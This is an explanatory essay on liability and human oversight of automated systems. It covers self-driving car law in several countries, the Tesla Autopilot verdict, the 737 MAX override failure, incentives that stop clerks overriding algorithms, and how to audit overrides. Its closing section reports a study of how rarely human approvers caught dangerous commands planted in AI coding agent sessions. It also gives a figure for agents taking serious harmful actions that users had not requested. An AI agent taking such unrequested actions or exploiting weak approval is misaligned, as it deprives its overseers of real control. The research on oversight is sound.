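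This arrangement suits software because an order to change it can correct thousands of cars, which a conviction over one crash cannot do. But it may not satisfy bereaved families who want somebody held to account in open court, as the families in the Air France and Air Algérie cases did. After a fatal crash under this Act, the user-in-charge may be immune and the company may have told the regulator everything, leaving nobody to prosecute.

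Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car that is driving itself injures someone, its insurer compensates them first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. A motorcyclist hit at 3:00:08 can therefore be compensated without proving whether the person or the software was in control.

### What is in force in Britain

Drivers cannot use the immunity yet because it requires an authorised car, and the authorisation scheme is unfinished. The government aims to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

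Smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have come into force first. Since 1 January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Digital Policy Alert also reports that most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May.

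The government must also issue a *statement of safety principles*, which guides decisions about whether a car is safe enough to authorise. Under the Act, the principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The 2026 consultation has not settled the principles, which were still a draft on 10 September, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft covers obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, adapting to weather, behaving predictably, operating within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

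Those details could decide cases. If a car stops in a live motorway lane because nobody took over, somebody has to judge whether the car dealt with the situation "safely". Without a measurable standard, the user-in-charge cannot know how much protection she has.

### Germany's obvious circumstances

Since a 2017 amendment, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers using a highly automated system to turn away from the traffic and the controls. They must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system signals them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver.

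The duty to respond to a request is reasonable if the request comes early enough. The duty to notice obvious circumstances is harder to defend, because it requires a person who is allowed to stop watching to catch a failure the machine missed.

How harsh this is depends on what "obvious" means. It could cover only things that would reach someone absorbed in a book, such as a burst tyre, a violent swerve or other drivers sounding their horns, or it could cover anything she would have seen if she had looked up. The first reading makes better sense of the law, since a duty to notice everything would cancel the permission to turn away. But courts apply the clause after a crash, when it is easiest to call a warning sign obvious.

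Suppose fog thickens over five minutes while she reads, and the car continues without issuing a takeover request and hits a broken-down van. In Britain, she would be immune as the user-in-charge. In Germany, a prosecutor could argue that she should have noticed the fog. The only sure way to avoid that argument is to keep watching the road, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. The German clause therefore preserves a weaker form of Woods's double bind.

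A duty to take over when the car fails to react to a danger serves a purpose. A driver who sees that a tyre has burst, understands that the car has not reacted and goes back to her book deserves some blame, but the British immunity for a "user-in-charge" would protect her from prosecution for how the car drove. A law could hold her responsible, but not a driver who was reading and did not notice fog, by limiting the duty to dangers the driver actually recognised.

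German compensation law favors victims over drivers. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries even when not at fault. The driver is also liable unless she shows that she was not at fault. The car must record when control passed between the driver and the system and when the system requested a takeover, which gives her some evidence.

A 2021 amendment allowed driverless cars in approved areas and created the *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the car from outside or approve a particular manoeuvre. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. The car must detect when it needs help, propose manoeuvres, supply the data needed to judge them, and stop safely if necessary. It must also not carry out an instruction that would endanger people.

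The supervisor's job is fairer than watching a screen for the one moment when the software fails, because the car itself has to cope in an emergency. She can still end up in a double bind if she can choose only from the proposed manoeuvres and the camera view is too poor to judge them. The duty to supply data helps only if the data are good enough to base a decision on.

### Moving penalties to the company in France, California and China

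France's ordinance of April 2021 resembles the British scheme, but it exposes the manufacturer to criminal liability. While an automated system is driving within its conditions of use, the driver is not criminally responsible for its manoeuvres. She becomes responsible again if she takes control, fails to do so by the end of the transition period, or ignores police instructions or the rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. If the system injures or kills someone while it is driving, the manufacturer can be convicted if the prosecution proves it was at fault. Families may therefore see a manufacturer prosecuted in cases where Britain might have no one to prosecute, though proving a company's fault can take many years, as the Air France case showed.

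In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket, because tickets went to drivers. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company responsible for a driverless car. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a company with hundreds of cars, that threat matters far more than the price of a traffic ticket. But a notice is not a fine, so its force depends on whether the department acts when notices accumulate.

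China's proposal would apply to privately owned cars. On 25 August 2026, the national legislature began considering a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with traffic violations that occur while a vehicle's automated function is active. The draft defines automated vehicles as those that perform the whole driving task under their design conditions, which includes Level 3 cars.

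*Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial guide to the draft, explains that a company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automated function must prove it. This is the opposite of Britain's burden of proof. The police could also retrieve the car's data after a crash.

But *Draft Revision*, the unofficial English translation of the draft, contains no rule in its automated-driving chapter on how long a person has to take over or what happens if she does not. A carmaker could therefore argue that the function was no longer active because the car had handed back control a second before the violation. Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry at North China University of Technology, told Liu (2026) of National Business Daily that later rules would need to require tamper-proof records of the system's state and the time of the takeover. He also wanted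 the party with more information, usually the carmaker, to carry more of the burden of proof after accidents.

The draft shifts responsibility for penalties more clearly than responsibility for compensation. The insurer pays first, and ordinary fault rules determine who covers the rest. When a car hits a blameless pedestrian, the "motor vehicle party" pays, but the chapter on automated vehicles does not specify whether that means the owner or the carmaker. Manufacturers remain liable for defects, but an injured person may find defects hard to prove. An owner could therefore avoid the traffic penalty and still face a claim for damages.

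The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The final wording may differ.

### The line that leaves the driver liable

All these laws depend on a boundary between automated driving and driver assistance. Suppose two cars each drive 40 kilometres across a city without human intervention and then run the same red light. The maker is responsible for the violation if the car has an authorised self-driving feature, but the driver is responsible if it has a Level 2 system, even though both systems did the same driving.

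There are reasons for the boundary. The driver of the Level 2 car had a duty to watch, and a watchful driver would often have seen the light in time. Drivers also could not follow a law that measured how much control each of them had from second to second. But the boundary gives the wrong result when a Level 2 car fails so suddenly that no driver could have reacted. The driver then has a duty to watch but no control, and she has no statutory immunity.

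Safety drivers are in the same position. When a company tests software that will later drive without anybody in the car, the law normally treats the employee behind the wheel as the driver. In Tempe, the operator was responsible for the driving, but Uber decided how the system braked and how many people rode in the car.

The boundary also lets a carmaker that is not ready to answer for its system sell it as driver assistance and leave the customer responsible. In China, responsibility would not change for the great majority of cars with such systems. Industry analyst Cui Dongshu, quoted by Wu (2026) in the business news outlet Yicai, put the share of new-energy passenger cars with Level 2 assistance at 65 percent. The first two Level 3 models received conditional approval only in December 2025.

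Legislators have tried to stop companies from advertising driver assistance as self-driving. China's draft would ban promotion that does not match a system's actual operating conditions. British rules that restrict certain marketing terms to authorised vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Accurate marketing should reduce misplaced trust, but it cannot give a driver more time to brake. Civil courts therefore still have to decide whether the maker of an assistance system should share the cost of a crash.

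### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

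Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally the driver. Tesla also argued that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective system and failed to warn drivers properly, which did not require them to show that McGee was blameless.

Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge mentioned a 2016 Tesla promotional video in the ruling that sent the case to trial. The video included a statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that presents the driver as a legal formality weakens its later argument that everything depended on the driver.

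In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest (Claims Journal, 2026). The jurors put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total to $243 million, nearly three-quarters of all the money awarded.

A criminal court would have had to convict or acquit each defendant, but the civil jury could hold McGee mainly responsible for looking away and still make Tesla pay for a design that let him do it. Dividing the fault reflects more closely how the crash happened, but Tesla's 33 percent share is the jurors' judgement, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 20 or 50.

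The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to throw out the award. They consider the punitive damages excessive and object to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla.

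The objection about standard features has some force, because engineers can't learn from a verdict which design would have been good enough, only that one jury, six years after the crash, found this one inadequate. But if following the industry's standard were always a defence, a whole industry could adopt weak driver monitoring and no company would be liable. A regulator that sets minimum requirements in advance would solve both problems better than a jury.

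Legislators could also change the law in the companies' favour. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Whether immunity makes people careless

People who will not be held responsible for a crash may take less care to prevent one. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge who glances up and sees a child in the road has no duty under traffic law to brake unless the car has issued a demand for her to take control. She has strong moral reasons to brake, and usually wants to avoid a crash herself, but the criminal law no longer gives her another reason.

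The loss from the immunity is probably small if the car is safe without a human monitor. Punishing people for not watching does little good when even willing people miss rare events, as Mackworth's clock experiment suggested. The immunity also leaves in place most of the duties a person can realistically fulfil, such as staying sober and responding to a demand to take over. If the car is not safe without a monitor, the mistake was to authorise it, and removing the immunity would only conceal that mistake by blaming the driver.

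Liability can also make the company more careful. In an invented example, fitting a better sensor to 100,000 cars costs £50 a car, or £5 million, and prevents ten crashes that would each cause £1 million of harm. A company that has to pay for the harm saves £5 million overall by fitting the sensor. If drivers and their insurers pay instead, the company saves £5 million by leaving it out, and no driver can install it alone. The argument fails if penalties are tiny or if insurers never recover their money from manufacturers, so the British scheme will depend on whether the regulator and insurers use their powers.

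### Who sets the clock

The length of the transition period determines when responsibility moves to the driver, so the company that designs the car has an interest in keeping it short. Suppose 100 drivers receive a demand to take over, and five of them need 12 seconds to do so. A 15-second period protects all of them until they have control, but an eight-second period makes those five responsible for the car four seconds before they can control it. The shorter period would shift responsibility for a crash in those four seconds from the company to the driver without making the car safer.

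The British Act limits this in two ways. The government must impose requirements that make the period long enough, and the driver's immunity returns if the car fails to deal safely with a driver who does not respond. A company therefore gains less from a short period than it would under a law that switched liability to the driver when the time ran out. But the Act's phrase "reasonably practicable" leaves room for negotiation, and companies will know far more than officials about how their cars and customers behave.

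A company could also protect itself by issuing takeover demands too often. If the car issues one whenever its software registers slight uncertainty, the person will more often be driving when something goes wrong. Frequent demands also teach people to expect false alarms.

A regulator could counter these incentives by setting a minimum takeover period based on tests of ordinary owners, including the slowest, and requiring a longer one where the road or speed makes takeovers harder. It could also make companies publish how often their cars demand a takeover, how many demands go unanswered, and how many crashes follow within, say, 30 seconds of a handover. A company that had shortened the period for its own benefit would then have to explain why crashes clustered just after its responsibility ended.

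## Testing whether a right to override is real authority

An office worker who checks a program's recommendations is held responsible for the result because her screen has a button marked "override". The button gives her formal authority, as the brake pedal does for the driver of a Level 2 car. Whether she can change the outcome depends on the circumstances in which she works, and an employer, investigator or court can test whether they allow it.

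### Six conditions for a working override

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that recommends stopping a disabled man's payments because it has confused his bank account with a stranger's. A clerk has to approve or override the recommendation. She needs six things to correct the mistake, and the table gives an example of what happens when each is missing.

The last column compares them with the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. These are *causal power* over the system or its effects, *epistemic access* (knowing enough about the situation and how to act on it), *self-control*, and *fitting intentions* (wanting to do the job properly).

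| The clerk needs | Without it | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the machine | Her screen shows only the program's summary, which repeats the wrong balance | Epistemic access |
| Time | She has 40 seconds, and the bank statement takes five minutes to find | Epistemic access, and in extreme cases causal power |
| Competence | She finds the statement but cannot interpret it | None of its own |
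| Options beyond accept and reject | She cannot keep the payments going while the bank checks the account | Causal power |
| An order that takes effect | She overrides, and an overnight update stops the payments again | Causal power |
| No penalty for using it | She sees the mistake but fears for her job | Fitting intentions |

Extra options are not always necessary. A worker beside a factory robot may need only a working stop button. The clerk needs more options because she suspects a mix-up but cannot yet prove it, so neither final answer is right.

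Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition because it means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. An auditor should still list it separately, because training may fix a lack of competence when a better screen would not.

Their conditions also include the overseer's state and intentions, which the table omits. A clerk could have all six things and be too exhausted to use them, or could dislike disabled people and let the mistake stand. The table covers what an organisation has to provide, so its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though designers cannot prevent bad ones.

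Penalties for overriding are the hardest case to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a *pseudo-option*, such as a stop button that does nothing, from a real option that is merely unattractive. By that distinction, a clerk who would be reprimanded for overriding still has causal power. But if most people in her position would give in to the threat, the employer cannot rely on the override.

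### How a penalty changes the decision

Let *p* be the probability, as the clerk sees it, that the program is wrong about this man. A mistaken override costs her *M*, perhaps a reprimand. Wrongly following the program costs her *F*, perhaps a complaint and a bad conscience. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and following has an expected cost of *p* × *F*. She does better to override only if:

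*p* > *M* / (*M* + *F*)

If wrongly overriding the program and wrongly following it are equally bad for her, she overrides whenever she thinks the program is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. If a mistaken override is nine times as bad for her, she waits until she is more than 90 percent sure. If wrongly following the program does her no harm, because everyone will blame the computer, the threshold is 100 percent and she never overrides.

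Suppose she has 60 cases a year in which the program is 70 percent likely to be wrong, and 20 in which it is 95 percent likely to be wrong. With equal penalties, she overrides all 80, correcting about 61 errors and introducing 19. With the ninefold penalty, she overrides only the 20, correcting 19 errors and introducing one. Her manager may be pleased that 95 percent of her overrides are now right instead of 76 percent, but she no longer corrects the other 42 errors.

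Paperwork has a similar effect. If she must report every override, and each report is a burden of size *R* whether or not she turns out to be right, the threshold becomes (*M* + *R*) / (*M* + *F*). Once the report is as bad for her as wrongly following the program, she has no personal reason to override even when she is certain the program is wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reports may also deter someone who knows the output is wrong but doubts that she can explain why.

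Woods predicted that some people would stop overriding altogether, and this can happen without anyone being lazy. A penalty makes the clerk want more evidence before she acts but doesn't change her ability to spot errors, so training her to spot them would not restore her willingness to act.

The right threshold depends on the harm each mistake would do, so it is not always fifty percent. If wrongly stopping the payments would make the man homeless, while wrongly continuing them would cost the office £200, the clerk should override on much weaker suspicion. Removing penalties therefore means matching what she personally stands to lose from a mistake to the harm it would do to other people. An employer can do that and still discipline a clerk who overrides recommendations to help her friends.

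### The override on the Boeing 737 MAX

A physical override can also fail, even when nobody punishes the person who uses it. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. They made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allowed. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

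MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor failed, pilots could pull on the column, move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches under their thumbs, or cut off electric power to the stabiliser trim and turn a wheel by hand.

The thumb switches worked, but using them also reset MCAS. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), the software moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. If the pilots did not fully reverse each movement, the movements added up until pulling on the column could no longer counter them.

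Some people at Boeing had foreseen this. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes a 2016 email warning that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The email's writer did not think this was a safety issue.

The flight manual and crew training did not include MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, so pilots could hardly plan for it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a problem they already knew, and respond within four seconds. But a failed sensor also set off several other alarms that do not accompany an ordinary runaway stabiliser. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test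 pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff concluded that apparently nobody at Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air crew tried to counter MCAS but did not carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, and all 189 people aboard died. An earlier Lion Air crew had survived the same problem. According to the Indonesian findings published by AirInsight, they eventually noticed the stabiliser moving, cut off its power and flew on with the hand wheel. The override could therefore work if a crew found it soon enough.

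After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised runaway stabiliser procedure. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut off the power on 10 March 2019, after MCAS had acted twice. This stopped MCAS but left the pilots with only the hand wheel, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Aerodynamic forces on the tail probably made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

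The previous model, the 737 NG, would have given the pilots another option. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, explain that one of its two cutout switches could disable the automatic movements and leave the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either cutout switch disabled the thumb switches as well. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates he had no doubt that the old arrangement would have saved the Ethiopian flight.

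Lemme is probably too certain. Boeing replied that its procedure had always called for both switches, and two experienced 737 pilots knew of no procedure that used only one. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant, added that a pilot pulling with all his strength needs something simple to do. But Boeing could have kept the old switches and written a simple procedure for them once it knew how MCAS could fail.

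Boeing's checklist suggested that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting off its power. The Ethiopian crew had countered only some of the nose-down movement, and people still disagree about how much this matters. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone, and that American and French investigators harshly criticised their report. Even if the crew made a mistake, they had to act quickly and in the right order, while several alarms were sounding, for their override to work.

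Boeing's redesign reduced the need for an override. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure.

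### When staff may reject the advice but rarely do

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile. According to figures published by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

That override rate would be appropriate if the program misclassified only six people in every 1,000. But the explanations for it are worrying, because they included lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. A right to override works only if clerks have time to use it and don't fear their supervisors' reaction. Their belief that the computer was objective suggests that they had little independent basis for disagreeing with it. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019.

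A lawsuit over naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, also concerns this kind of pressure. naviHealth's nH Predict program estimated how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's estimate, and that staff who strayed from it risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that target would allow a difference of less than five hours.

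Patients' families sued UnitedHealth that year. They allege that the company used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement and that patients who appealed a refusal won more than 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and families and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead and dismissed the others, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

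Very few patients appealed, and those with strong cases had more reason to, so the 90 percent figure does not show that nine in ten refusals were wrong. The alleged target matters more for judging whether the right to override was real. If STAT's account is right, an employee could formally disagree with the program but had a strong personal reason not to, and UnitedHealth's description of it as a guide would fit the formal rules but not how the program was used in practice.

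### Whether people override the right cases

Even people who are free to override may do it badly. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in equipment. Its designers expected the technicians to collect data and carry out instructions, but the instructions were often incomplete, and the program couldn't handle some problems. Technicians needed their own knowledge to redirect the program, and those who took an active part did better than those who passively followed it.

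In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. London police, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but they typically made matters worse by detaining people whom the program had recommended releasing.

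The judges' behaviour may reflect personal risks as well as poor judgement. A released defendant who commits a crime can damage a judge's career, while a defendant whom the judge detained unnecessarily never gets the chance to show that release would have been safe. If wrongly following a release recommendation harms the judge nine times as much as wrongly overriding it, the judge will override whenever the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 10 percent.

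Ben Green also objects that oversight policies make bad programs look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". Green argues that if a program needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. His argument is persuasive for predictable errors, but even a good program will sometimes receive false data, and someone has to notice when it does.

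In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did notice when a program gave them wrong scores. The staff decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some scores, so the researchers could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

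| Calls | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All calls flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Calls flagged only because of the fault | 57% |
| Calls shown a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff were thus less likely to follow a flag when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject any flag. They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score would have triggered the flag, they investigated about as often no matter how low the displayed score was. When they investigated calls with understated scores of 11 to 15, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of other calls with those scores.

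The result is encouraging, but staff still investigated most of the wrongly flagged calls. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the correct score is also a prediction and could have been only slightly below the threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff heard the call, could look up the original records and had learned to do the job before the program was introduced. Staff therefore had independent information and competence. The study cannot show which of these mattered most, or whether staff who start after the program's introduction will do as well.

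In a study published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their freedom to reject the advice did not protect applicants.

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues (2026) shows that giving people more actions to choose from does not by itself improve their decisions. In the first nine flights, a correct action existed and the AI system always left it available. People with two or four available actions chose no more accurately than people with all six, and only those with a single action did better. Participants rarely used their right to reject every action. The researchers think this was probably because rejecting every action could not save the drone, which made it a pseudo-option.

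### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

The quality of an override can determine the affected person's legal rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law.

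Under European regulators' guidance, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" without opening the file. The guidance requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator has written that a "rubber-stamped" decision can still fall under the article. Read literally, the article would not apply to such decisions, which would give employers a reason to hire clerks only to approve them.

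Ben Green identifies three elements in the policies that call for meaningful involvement: the reviewer can disagree with the program, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. These correspond roughly to authority, competence and independent information. None of them concerns what happens to a reviewer who disagrees, so a clerk could meet all three on paper while working under a ninefold penalty.

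SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan. This brings legal responsibility closer to control, because the agency can explain and correct the score, while a bank employee who sees only the number cannot.

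Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the UK version of Article 22, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, contest it and have a person intervene.

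An organisation does not owe people those safeguards if its decisions have meaningful human involvement, so it matters who judges whether the involvement is meaningful. The Act allows ministers to specify what counts but sets no measurable test. According to Ben Green, some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with a program as a sign that no human is really deciding. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion but a poor test, because an employer could pass it by telling staff to reject 5 percent of recommendations.

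### Auditing an override

A low override rate can mean that the program is accurate, that the reviewers miss its errors, or that they are afraid to act, so the rate alone doesn't show whether their right to override is real authority. A high rate is also ambiguous. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed.

An auditor can tell these apart by mixing recommendations known to be wrong, and an equal number known to be right, into the reviewers' normal work. The auditor intercepts the decisions before they affect anyone. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a version of this test. The results below are invented.

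| Reviewer | Override rate in normal work | Planted errors overridden | Correct recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5% | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ben | 0.5% | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Carla | 30% | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Ana's low override rate suggests that the program makes few errors. Ben has the same rate but misses most errors or lets them pass. Carla overrides most often but cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

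The auditor can learn which problem Ben has by asking him to record, confidentially, how likely he thinks each recommendation is to be wrong. If he gives the planted errors low probabilities, he may need better information or training. If he gives most of them 80 percent and still approves them, he is unwilling to act on what he sees. Someone who overrides only above 90 percent acts as if a mistaken override would be nine times as bad for him as a mistaken approval. That ratio is a rough estimate because people often judge probabilities poorly.

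Planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, because even inattentive reviewers can catch obvious mistakes. There should also be enough of them that a reviewer who catches some errors is unlikely to miss them all by chance. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches one in seven on average still has about a 5 percent chance of missing every one. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

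Comparing reviewers' normal override rates takes less work and can show an auditor where to look. The comparison is fair only if the office assigns cases at random, since someone who handles the most complicated files should override more often. If one manager's whole team almost never overrides, or if everybody's rate fell the month after a colleague was disciplined, the auditor should suspect that reviewers are penalized for overriding.

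Personnel records can confirm whether a right to override is real authority. The auditor should compare what happened to people who wrongly overrode the program with what happened to people who wrongly followed it, including their appraisals, bonuses, shifts and dismissals. If only the first group suffered, reviewers will have noticed that overriding is riskier for them. The comparison should also include the time it takes to justify an override.

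*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for AI companies, suggests one way to protect people who object. Before acting on each important decision, the company would record the decision, who made it and who challenged it. The public summary would name whoever overruled a warning, while only an outside supervisor would learn who had given it. People would then risk more by ignoring a warning and less by giving one. In a team of three, though, a manager could still easily guess who had objected.

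Finally, the auditor should follow a sample of overrides to the end. In the benefits office, that means checking a month later whether the disabled man received his money. In an aircraft, it means testing whether ordinary pilots can turn the wheel when the stabiliser is far out of position. After the MAX crashes, the FAA required an analysis and test of the force needed to turn the wheel, and testers used a mock-up of the wheels to measure how hard pilots could turn them.

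## Assigning people to oversee AI systems

The manager who creates an oversight job decides what the overseer will see, how fast they must work and what they may stop. She can therefore do more than an auditor, who can only test an override that somebody already has. If she chooses carelessly, the result is *nominal oversight*, in which a person officially oversees the system but has too little information, time, skill or power to change outcomes.

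In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing someone does not in itself count as success. A manager who accepts that standard should first ask whether a human overseer can add anything, then settle which decisions the overseer sees, how many they handle an hour, what powers they have, and who is accountable if they miss something.

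### Whether a person can add anything

Some of the most direct evidence comes from AI coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

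The company therefore had a research vendor plant errors in coding sessions. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. An automated check judged the same commands. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

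| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89 percent. For someone deciding whether to create an oversight post, the most important result is how much the testers added to the check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

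Anthropic sells the agent and was arguing for the automated check, which it made the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and a developer guarding her company's database might check more carefully. She would have to be much more careful, though, because testers blocked only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

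Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An overseer adds most when he has information the system lacks, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did because they had heard the call. If he has no extra information, the manager should run a trial on the same cases with and without him, and subtract the errors he introduces from those he removes. If the trial shows no gain, the money would be better spent on the system. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required when it undermines the overseer's responsibility and the human adds no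 real benefit.

### Which decisions reach the overseer

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, but only 3 percent of its individual commands. This suggests that users read the plans, though not that they catch 39 percent of dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan just because she wants a different feature. Users also have an advantage in judging plans because they know what they want.

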